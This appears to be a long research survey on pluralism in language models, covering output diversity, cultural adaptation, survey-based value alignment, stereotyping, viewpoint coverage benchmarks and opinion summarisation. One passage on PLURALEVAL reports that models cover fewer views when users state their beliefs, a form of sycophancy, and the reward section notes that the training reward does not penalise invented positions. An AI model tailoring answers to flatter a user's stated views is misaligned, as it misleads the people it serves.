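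Reasoning settings can also affect how unusual a model's answers are. Parikh measured this in bits by comparing each model's answers with those of all the other models, where each extra bit means an answer is half as common. For 25 models that let users turn off reasoning before the reply, the average was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. Turning it off may make a model worse at other things.

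### Changing the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" on 12 topics. The most effective one described the model as a poet known for startling imagery who avoids clichés. With this wording, one measure of variety in the embeddings of all the models' answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent.

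The effective number of distinct ideas was 3.3 with the plain prompt and 4.0 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra embedding variety may therefore come from different wording for the same ideas. The count is uncertain because the labelling model could not classify 20 per cent of the plain answers and about 40 per cent of the answers under the strongest rewordings. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

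Models asked for something unusual can also converge on a few new answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian and rambutan together made up 78 per cent of the answers.

Asking for several answers in one reply is more promising, and it also produced more varied candidates for preference training. *NoveltyBench* found that generating new answers in the same conversation increased variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tests sets of 2, 8 and 32 answers, instructing the model to make them diverse, and measures entropy over all the answers pooled together. Developers using this method should also pool answers from many conversations, because a model may produce the same varied list every time.

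Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed to counter raters' preference for familiar text, also prompts the model for probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." Ordinary software then draws one joke from the list. Leaving the draw to software is sensible because *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model may be able to describe the right proportions without being able to follow them.

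Asking for probabilities may add little if the aim is simply to collect more answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), researchers asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions. A Llama model covered 93.8 per cent of the answers when asked for probabilities and 92.4 per cent when asked only for a list. GPT-4o did worse with probabilities, covering 87.2 per cent compared with 92.8 per cent for a list alone.

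Peter and colleagues had the four commercial models brainstorm before answering questions about climate solutions. This brought back a few of the neglected topics, but alternative economic systems remained nearly absent and clean transport became rarer. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, stayed closer to the base models' range of topics, though it also brought up some topics more often than others.

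### Mixing several models

Switching models adds more variety than asking one model again. In Davey and colleagues' data, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for repeated answers from one model. Answers from two people still differed more than answers from two models.

The census points to the same limit. If three assistants all give "oak" most often and share the same runner-up, consulting each of them adds little. Models from the same family also share some of their rare answers, so a developer who wants variety should choose models from different families. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that no one model gave the most varied answers to every prompt. It describes a router, a program trained to pick a model for each prompt.

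### Why random variety does not represent people

All these remedies can raise a diversity score without making the model represent people's views any more accurately. Entropy depends on the sizes of the groups, not on which answer each group gives. Suppose 70 per cent of residents want car-free streets, 20 per cent want exemptions and 10 per cent want no change. A model that swaps the first and last figures has the same effective number of answers as the residents, about 2.2, but it would have to change 60 per cent of its answers to match theirs.

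More varied answers can be less accurate. Country was one of the two categories in which Parikh found models' answers less concentrated than people's. Two thirds of the American students named the United States first, while the models did so only twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over countries such as Japan, France and Canada. The models' answers are better for an imaginative travel quiz but much less accurate as a description of those students.

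Random draws also break the links between one person's opinions. Somebody who believes that children owe their parents a home will probably apply that belief to questions about inheritance and work. A model that draws a new position for each question may match the population on every question and still never sound like any of its members. To represent those people, a developer needs evidence about which views occur together and why people hold them, which raising the temperature doesn't provide.

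## Adapting to a culture without stereotyping its members

Developers rarely have detailed evidence about each user's views, so many rely on the user's language or country instead. Suppose a woman in Mumbai asks an assistant where her ageing mother should live. A model that ignores her location may treat a care home as the normal choice, as it might for someone in Ohio. One that adapts too readily may tell her that Indian daughters take their mothers in, even though she asked because she is unsure whether to do that.

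### What each method assumes about the user

Some products adapt only by answering in the user's language. But people who share a language may not share a culture. Portuguese speakers in Lisbon, São Paulo and Luanda, for example, may differ about family duty. Models also often fail to connect a language with local life. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". Across seven models and four languages, English questions with an added phrase such as "I live in Turkey" usually produced a share of locally correct answers at least 10 percentage points higher than the same questions in the local language with no country named. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual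 != Multicultural*, also warn that a model can be skilled in a language without representing culture appropriately.

A prompt that states the user's country assumes that the country is relevant to the question and that the user wants it considered. A role description assumes that a country has a typical member. For example, one prompt in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) begins "You are an average human being born in", followed by the country. With a forecasting prompt, the model predicts how someone from the country would answer. This assumes nothing about the user, so it suits research better than advice.

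In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared these prompts on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They measured the gap between a model's answer and the spread of answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

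| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "The user is from…" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as a person from…" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "Predict how a person from… would answer" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Even for GPT-5.4, forecasting only cut the gap from 0.343 to 0.270. The gap could not have reached zero, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population. If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer leaves a gap of 0.5. The prompts helped most on religion, gender roles and work, and least on trust in institutions and democracy.

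Developers can also train on local text and local raters' choices, assuming that these carry local values, but the evidence for this is mixed. According to *PLURAL*, regional models often learn the local language but still reflect American values. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models prioritise autonomy while Chinese models favour harmony. But when *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) placed ten models on a map of survey values, the Chinese models fell on the same "self-expression" side as the Western ones. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right, but a developer cannot assume that a locally built model reflects local values.

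### How a country average misleads

The most ambitious method trains a model on a country's survey answers, and its success depends on what counts as a match between the model's answers and the country's. Suppose a survey asks whether adult children should take ageing parents into their homes, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Half the country answers 1 and the other half answers 5, so the average is 3.

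| Model's answers | Error against the average | People who share the model's view | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | None | 1 |
| Always 1 | 2 | Half | 0.5 |
| 1 half the time, 5 half the time | 0 | All, across repeated answers | 0 |

Comparing each model with the country's average answer gives a perfect score to the model that represents nobody and the worst of the three scores to the model that agrees with half the country. Using the most common answer does not solve the problem, because the country's "view" would jump from one end of the scale to the other if one person in a thousand changed sides.

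### Turning survey answers into training data

*PLURAL*, published in July 2026, starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The paper keeps 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and drops 18 about personal habits or perceptions, such as whether elections are fair. It then selects 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match that country's mix of sex, age and education.

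A language model received one respondent's demographic details and answers to one group of survey questions. It wrote five everyday requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that opposed them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the reply that fits the respondent's values advises against it. A second step expanded the replies into normal assistant answers. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and judged 98 per cent faithful to the survey answers, but found errors such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

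The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested each version on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with the country's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers:

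MAE = (1/9) Σ |model's average score − country's score|

For India, this mean absolute error fell 27.7 per cent, from 1.304 to 0.943. The smallest reduction was 15.7 per cent, for Japan. Telling the original model the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. With about 5,000 training examples for India, data based on survey answers cut the error by 18.1 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for data built from invented Indian personas.

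In a blind evaluation, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of answers and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. For 104 of them, the pairs came from the adapted model and the original. The estimated chance of choosing the adapted model was 72 per cent in India, 71 per cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The other 72 compared answers from the adapted model with answers from a model trained on Community Alignment, and the adapted model had a clear lead only in India.

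These results show that the answers seemed more typical, but not that people wanted them. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japan values harmony but "I personally place more importance on individual expression". The researchers also picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary requests.

The five adapted models also remained similar to each other. On average, the real countries' profiles were 0.494 points apart and the models' only 0.089, or 18 per cent as far. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that suits several countries at once. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies preserved more of the difference, up to 30 per cent. The test compares averages, so it cannot show whether a model for India represents Indians who disagree with each other.

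### Accurate agents can still be too alike

The same problem arises when a developer runs several AI agents together and gives each one a different culture, perhaps to simulate an international panel. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, studied such systems in June 2026, using 19 cultures and 18 models. Each agent answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers measured accuracy by how close an agent came to its country's most common answers, and diversity by how far apart the agents were from each other:

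Diversity of two agents = 100 × √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²

Here xₖ and yₖ are the two agents' answers to question k, and Δₖ is the largest possible difference. On a single four-point question, answers of 1 and 4 score 100, while answers of 2 and 3 score 33. A system's score is the average over all pairs of agents.

The main test used agents for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The countries' own most common answers scored 44.07 for diversity. The best system, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played all five roles, scored 36.12, and GPT-5.4 scored 25.06. Assigning different models to different countries helped only a little. Accuracy and diversity were largely uncorrelated across the 18 models (r = −0.12), although with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.37. Grok 3's agents, for example, stayed fairly close to their countries' answers but also gave answers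 similar to each other's.

Letting the agents see one another's answers before answering again reduced diversity in every system tested, by 1.27 points on average, and further rounds never restored it. This was a limited form of discussion, since the agents did not debate the answers.

Xu and colleagues also tried participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Five agents each chose four of 13 projects, such as health, security or culture, and repeated the vote 20 times. The researchers compared the least and most diverse sets of five cultures, with Claude Opus 4.7 playing every role. The most diverse set spread its votes much more widely than the least diverse set, which concentrated on a few projects. But the two sets represented different countries, which may have different priorities, so the comparison does not prove that diversity caused the wider spread.

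The human benchmark represents each country only by its most common answers, so it treats a 51:49 split as unanimous. This can exaggerate differences between countries, and it leaves out disagreement within them.

### Measuring agreement within a group

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, tests how far members of a group share a pattern of answers. It correlates each respondent's answers with every other respondent's, then finds the single pattern that best accounts for those correlations. Respondents who follow the pattern closely get high "competence" scores, which measure agreement with the group rather than knowledge, and their answers count for more in the estimated consensus. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, ACL 2026) applied the method to language models.

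The share of variation that the main pattern explains shows how strong the consensus is. If every pair among 100 people has a correlation of 0.2, the main pattern explains (1 + 99 × 0.2)/100, or about 21 per cent, of the variation. At a correlation of 0.8, it explains about 80 per cent. A model can therefore get a group's consensus right and still make the group look far more united than it is.

Pothugunta and Lalor compared survey respondents' answers in ten countries with 60 sets of model answers per country, one for each combination of ten models and six prompts. The table gives results for five countries with little ethnic diversity, including Japan and Germany.

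| Topic | Questions where the models' consensus matched people's | Variation explained: models minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.121 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.150 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.305 |

On corruption, the models' most common answer matched people's, but a larger share of the models gave it. On science and technology, the models' answers varied less than people's and often clustered on the wrong one. On happiness, their answers varied more than people's. These figures come from a mixed panel of models, so a developer would need to repeat the test with many answers from a single product.

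The evenly split country can also produce a false result on this test. If the two camps give opposite answers to every question, a single pattern explains all the variation, and half the people follow it in reverse. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula drops the minus signs, so it would indicate a perfect consensus at the midpoint. Real camps seldom disagree about everything, but a developer should check for negative scores before treating a high figure as agreement.

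### Scores that change with the wording

All these tests depend on a model's survey answers reflecting something stable about the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged this assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or the option's text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

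The answer options in a test can also make a model appear biased. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, it favoured some nationalities. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured this instability with a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

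Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.5 points between runs and 0.8 between wordings, while different models vary by 1 point. The ratio of the model's combined variation to the variation between models is 1.3, so one test isn't enough to reliably distinguish that model from the average one. This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of a model and a question. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries.

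Changing the language does not avoid the problem. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' economic views in Spanish and English. Only one of five models showed a clear shift in a particular direction on the official questions, but four did when the questions were paraphrased.

Defenders of survey tests can reply that some findings survive these changes. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell on its self-expression side, which supports the broad claim that models lean Western, but not the claim that a particular model "thinks like" a particular country. Khan and colleagues do not reject cultural testing, but recommend that researchers commit to their methods in advance. A developer can also vary the wording, include a neutral option and sample repeatedly. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using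 Survey Questions* (2026) found that always taking the model's most likely answer misjudges both its average fit and its spread. *PLURAL* answers part of the objection by using open-ended dilemmas, a separate cultural framework and human judges, but its automated test used only one neutral system prompt.

### Flattening and caricature

Critics also object that a model can come closer to a group's average while portraying its members badly. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that models can misportray groups and flatten the differences within them. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that simulated members of marginalised gender and ethnic groups described themselves in less varied and possibly stereotyped ways.

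*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models exaggerate how much identity determines opinion. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 per cent among simulated ones.

A model can flatten groups and caricature them through the same error. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, equally large group support a policy. Group membership then explains only 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. A model that always gives each group's majority answer portrays the first group as unanimously in favour and the second as unanimously against. This erases disagreement within the groups and exaggerates the difference between them, so membership explains 100 per cent of the variation in the model's answers.

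*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often gave very similar answers for groups that differ substantially among humans. A developer therefore has to check variation both within and between groups. Religious groups need particular care, since *SimBench* (2025) found that accuracy fell most when models simulated people defined by how religious they were. Its researchers chose questions on which groups differ sharply, so the drop would probably be smaller on other questions.

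Veselovsky and colleagues found that telling models the user's country made stories more alike and more stereotyped, although for GPT-4o the increase in similarity was small enough to be chance. As an alternative, they averaged the model's internal values separately for prompts with and without local context, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's internal values as it wrote. The resulting stories were local but kept their variety and were less stereotyped. This technique requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

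### Asking, inferring and letting users object

A product can infer a user's country when the answer depends on a local fact, such as a currency or public holiday, and a mistake is easy to spot. Inferring the user's values is riskier. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word, such as the name of a dish or city, often made a model adapt its answers. Someone who mentions a Japanese restaurant could therefore receive advice meant for a person raised in Japan.

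Even when a system correctly guesses someone's country, it still has to decide how much weight to give that country's norms. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on situations in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as whether to wait for an Indian host to begin eating or start while the food is hot. On average, models favoured preferences more in Western and Latin American settings, and norms more in much of Asia and the Middle East. They also favoured norms more when the guest and host came from the same country. A product with these tendencies would give an American more freedom to follow a personal preference than an Indian who asked the same question.

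Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to judge similar situations. People agreed least about situations in their own country. The researchers suggest that familiarity makes norms seem more negotiable. Telling models to answer as someone of a participant's country, age and gender did not consistently bring their answers closer to people's. No model was good at recognising which situations people disagreed about, and the highest correlation was 0.24.

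The assistant could therefore ask the woman in Mumbai one question before it recommends anything: "Do your family's expectations matter to you here, or would you rather start from what you and your mother want?" If a question would be intrusive, it could offer both approaches. People tire of questions, and some do not want to disclose their background, so asking makes most sense when the answer would change the advice.

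If the assistant infers something about the user, it should say so in the reply, for instance "I've assumed you want to follow local custom." *PLURAL*'s stated-country prompt included an instruction not to mention the country. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a product it would hide the assumption from the user, the only person who can correct it. If the woman replies that custom doesn't matter to her, the assistant should stop basing its advice on custom for the rest of the conversation, while still giving the same facts about Indian law and care costs. Developers can test this by running the same conversation with and without the correction.

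Community members can find errors that don't show up in a country score, provided the developer recruits people who disagree. For elder care in India, the developer should recruit daughters who refused to take a parent in, daughters who agreed, and parents. Borah and colleagues asked people separately what they would do and what others would consider appropriate, which keeps a reviewer's own view distinct from the norm. Reviewers should also be able to reject the question, because a survey written elsewhere may omit the choice that matters most to them.

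Online recruitment alone will miss many of these people. *PLURAL*'s researchers could not find enough evaluators in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on the platform they used, and 52 of their 68 Indian evaluators were under 30. A company that wants to serve older or rural users will probably have to work with local organisations, pay reviewers for their time, and give them the power to delay a release.

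## Covering many views in one answer or summary

An assistant that cannot tell which view a user holds can set out several instead of guessing. It faces much the same task when it summarises a large group's views. Suppose a town asks 1,000 residents what to do with a disused railway line. Seven hundred want a cycle path, 200 want trains again, and 100 want to leave the line to wildlife. An assistant might then answer a newcomer who asks what should happen to the line, or write up the consultation for the council.

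Coverage is a good test of both texts. For the write-up, the residents' replies determine which positions belong in it. For the answer, somebody first has to decide which views count as reasonable and find people who hold them. (An AI search summary is harder to test than either, because its range also depends on which pages the system retrieves.)

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

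A developer may think a sentence about "environmental concerns" covers the view of the 100 residents who want the line left alone, but the residents may disagree. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, therefore let people judge for themselves whether an answer represented them. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party, and gave each person three of 60 questions on subjects such as healthcare, religion and free speech. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

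An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4:

Coverage = viewpoints whose holders feel represented / all viewpoints found

A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the supporters of stricter laws (61 per cent of participants) and a group with a mixed position (5 per cent) would cover two of the six, for a score of 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by its share of participants, the same answer would score 0.66. Weighting suits questions with many rare views, but a model can leave out several small groups and lose little of its score.

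The eight models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. An answer that represented exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, so the models typically covered a little more than two. The score rose to 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models' answers represented it, so even consulting all eight would miss some viewpoints.

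The models did not simply side with the majority either. A model that represented only the largest group on every question would have had a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group often disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach. The smallest groups raise a different problem, because about 60 people answered each question and the result for a viewpoint held by 5 per cent of them depends on roughly three people's ratings.

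An answer can also seem neutral while covering few viewpoints, for example by taking a vague centrist line. On 15 political questions, models whose answers covered more viewpoints tended to be ones that people in an earlier study had judged more slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). The comparison included only seven models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.89 to 0.50. The result is still a good reason to measure coverage and neutrality separately.

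Collecting new human ratings for every version of a model is slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes seventh on the human ratings and first on the predicted ones. They report a rank correlation of 0.88, but they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation almost inevitable. A developer could use these predictions to catch large failures early, but not to choose between similar models.

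Another benchmark, PLURALEVAL, takes its viewpoints from real online discussions. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) explains that the benchmark breaks people's comments into single opinions, groups similar ones, and has a model judge which groups an answer expresses. Its developers report in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that answers cover fewer of these views when users reveal what they believe. A test whose questions state no beliefs would miss this form of sycophancy, so a developer should ask each question once with no stated belief and once from each side.

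### Training a model to cover more views

Models already tend to include several views in one answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes the apparent loss of diversity after post-training largely to this tendency and to the removal of unhelpful content. The low coverage scores suggest that these answers still leave out too many views.

Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses several small models, each trained on text from a different community, to comment on a question. A larger model then merges their comments into one answer. The method can bring in views that the larger model would not have raised. But it has to run several models for every answer, and the larger model can still leave out some of the comments.

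Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model both to list the perspectives on a question and to summarise them for the user. They took their reference views from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations paired with relevant moral perspectives, after removing near-duplicates and adding perspectives where there were fewer than five. They first fine-tuned small models on about 16,000 examples of the task, then trained them with group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that compares sampled answers.

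A program scores an answer by matching the answer's perspectives to the reference views. A simple similarity score is unreliable because two opposing views on a railway line, for example, share many words. The program therefore masks words from the question and accepts a match only if each text is the other's closest partner and their similarity exceeds a threshold. It then removes both from further matching, so one vague sentence cannot count as several views. On questions with five reference views, one model scored 54.6 out of 100 after training with this matching and 39.4 after training without it.

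The reward adds up three parts:

Reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of reference views that the answer matches, uniqueness is the share of its listed perspectives that are distinct, and format is worth up to 0.2. In practice, coverage and uniqueness rise in steps, but a simplified calculation shows what the reward encourages. Suppose there are five reference views and an answer has matched three of them. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth perspective.

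| Fourth perspective | Coverage | Uniqueness | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.40 |
| Another reference view | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.70 |
| A repeat of an earlier one | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.13 |
| A distinct view that nobody holds | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.40 |

The reward includes a uniqueness term that penalizes repetition. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the model's answers kept getting longer, because every extra line was another chance to match something. But the reward does not penalize the model for inventing a distinct position, because it lacks the validity check that Wu and Bodhwani recommend.

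After training, the models covered more views even when they weren't asked for several. The first column of scores below comes from a program that rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly an answer implies each reference view. The second comes from a modified version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of human raters.

| Model | Match with reference views | Modified benchmark |
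|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after Overton training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The small trained model clearly beats GPT-5.4 on questions like those it trained on, but not on the outside benchmark, so some of its advantage may come from learning ValuePrism's style and its typical list of perspectives. An AI model wrote those perspectives, and annotators only reviewed them afterwards. A model can therefore score high coverage in the first column and still leave out a community that the AI model overlooked. The natural next test would be to have people rate the trained models' answers.

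### Summarising thousands of opinions

Models leave out some views even when people have supplied their own opinions and the developer doesn't have to guess them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports the largest test so far. The study collected opinions from 300 people in the United States on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models then produced 750 summaries of sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymakers.

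The people who rated the summaries had not contributed the opinions that the models summarised. A faithful summary could therefore get a low rating for representation if the rater held a view that no contributor had expressed. A council checking its own report would do better to show it to the residents who took part.

The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model that predicts how a person would rate a summary, given that person's opinion. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. When they used the judge to compare 18 models, GPT-5-Mini came first with an average of 0.622, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B came last with 0.550. The judge's scale places a rating of 1 at 0.25 and a rating of 5 at 0.75, so these scores correspond to about 4.0 and 3.4 out of 5. The differences between leading models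 were much smaller. For the five models that people had rated, the judge's ranking on representation had a correlation of only 0.60 with the human ranking, so the exact order is unreliable.

Scores rose as the models received more opinions, but levelled off after about 100 opinions. A model that reads all 1,000 replies about the railway line may therefore not write a better report than one that reads a good sample of them.

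To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. They treated participants as a minority if they said they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. In a second analysis, they used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as the view that tariffs help to restart conversations about race.

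| Definition of minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Said their opinion differed from most people's | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Expressed an unusual opinion | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Chosen at random, as a check | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The gap is how much less well the summaries represented the minority than everyone else. The largest gap, 0.08, equals about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale, as big as the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models. The groups selected by the two definitions of the minority overlapped by less than 10 per cent, and the summaries represented both groups less well than other people.

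All these gaps are based on the judge model's scores, not on ratings from the minorities themselves, which is a weakness. Some of the people who felt outnumbered had written uncertain replies, such as "I'm not sure" whether tariffs would help. The judge may give low scores to vague or unusual opinions even when a summary treats them fairly. The random check rules out an effect of group size, but not this problem. The underrepresentation is probably real, since it appears under two different definitions, but its exact size is uncertain.

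### Counting opinions before writing

One possible reason for these omissions is that a summarising model determines what the group thinks while also writing the summary. If that judgement happens inside the model, nobody can inspect it.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separated merging opinions from writing the summary. They tested their method on film reviews, where critics openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40 per cent of films. A model first reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked seven aspects, such as the plot, the script and the pacing. Ordinary software then looks for the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics overall. A language model then turns each verdict into a sentence and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

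Merging the reviews with software first helped weak models most. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they preserved disagreements between critics. A small Llama model scored 1.18 when it had to combine the reviews itself and 6.42 when the software had already merged them. But GPT-5's score fell from 6.66 to 5.13. A strong model that reads the reviews directly can explain who disagrees and about what, and much of that information is missing from a list of merged verdicts.

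If the merging rule simply picks the verdict that conflicts with the fewest people, it amounts to a majority vote. When seven critics like a film's pacing and three dislike it, "good pacing" conflicts with three critics and "bad pacing" with seven, so the software chooses "good". In the railway consultation, the same rule would report only the support for a cycle path. The council's software should instead pass on the counts of 700, 200 and 100, along with some typical reasons for each position. The film study's separation of counting from writing would still be useful, because it lets someone check the numbers before a model writes any text. But its seven fixed aspects would not suit the consultation, since residents may raise issues that no designer thought to list.

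If there are too many replies to process, a developer can select some of them first. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) sort opinions by features such as topic and sentiment, then choose a small subset with about the same proportions as the whole. A subset of 100 railway replies would contain about 70, 20 and 10 from the three groups. This prevents a skewed sample, though the model's summary may still omit the ten replies from the smallest group.

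Another approach is to write several summaries and keep the best. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tried this on the narrower task of summarising the political left's or right's view of a topic from articles by that side. A small Llama model wrote nine summaries of each set of articles, and a second model scored them for coverage and for faithfulness, meaning the share of a summary's points that the articles support. The researchers also trained the first model to prefer its higher-scoring summaries. Human annotators then counted the key points.

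| Method | Points included | Points omitted | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Best of nine summaries | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on the scored summaries | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Both methods help, but even the trained model left out more than half of the key points. Choosing among drafts cannot recover a point that none of them contains. *ThreadSumm* (Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) combines the two approaches for online discussions. The system lists the separate points in a thread, then writes several drafts, and an AI judge selects the one with the best coverage and coherence. In a case study of one Bitcoin discussion, the summary represented 56 of the 62 source sentences.

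### Ten statements for 1,000 people

The council might want a list of ten statements that together convey what residents think, instead of a paragraph. Suppose residents approve every statement that expresses their own position and no others. Each statement for the cycle path then gets 700 approvals, each one for trains gets 200, and each one for wildlife gets 100. If the council takes the ten most approved statements, all ten will support the cycle path.

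| Method | Cycle path (700 people) | Trains (200) | Wildlife (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most approved | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional representation | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Every statement on the first list has majority support, but the list covers just one of the three positions, and three hundred people would agree with nothing on it.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) offers a mathematical guarantee against this. If n people share k statements, each statement should represent n/k of them, which here is 1,000/10, or 100 people. Suppose a group of at least 100 people would all rate some possible statement at or above a certain level. At least one member of that group must then be matched with a statement on the list that he or she rates at that level or higher. This means the list may not ignore any group that is large enough to deserve a statement and agrees on one.

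In the railway example, only the 7, 2, 1 split meets this requirement. Suppose the list instead had eight statements for the cycle path, one for trains and one for wildlife. The statement for trains could represent only 100 of the 200 people who want trains. The other 100 would each be matched with a statement they reject, even though they agree on one, which breaks the guarantee. Without the limit of 100 people per statement, this list would pass, because every group would have a statement on it.

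Fish and colleagues also give a procedure for building such a list:

1. A language model looks for the statement that some 100 people would all rate most highly, judging by the lowest rating among them.
2. The statement goes on the list, and those 100 people leave the pool.
3. The model repeats the search among the remaining 900, then 800, until the list has ten statements.

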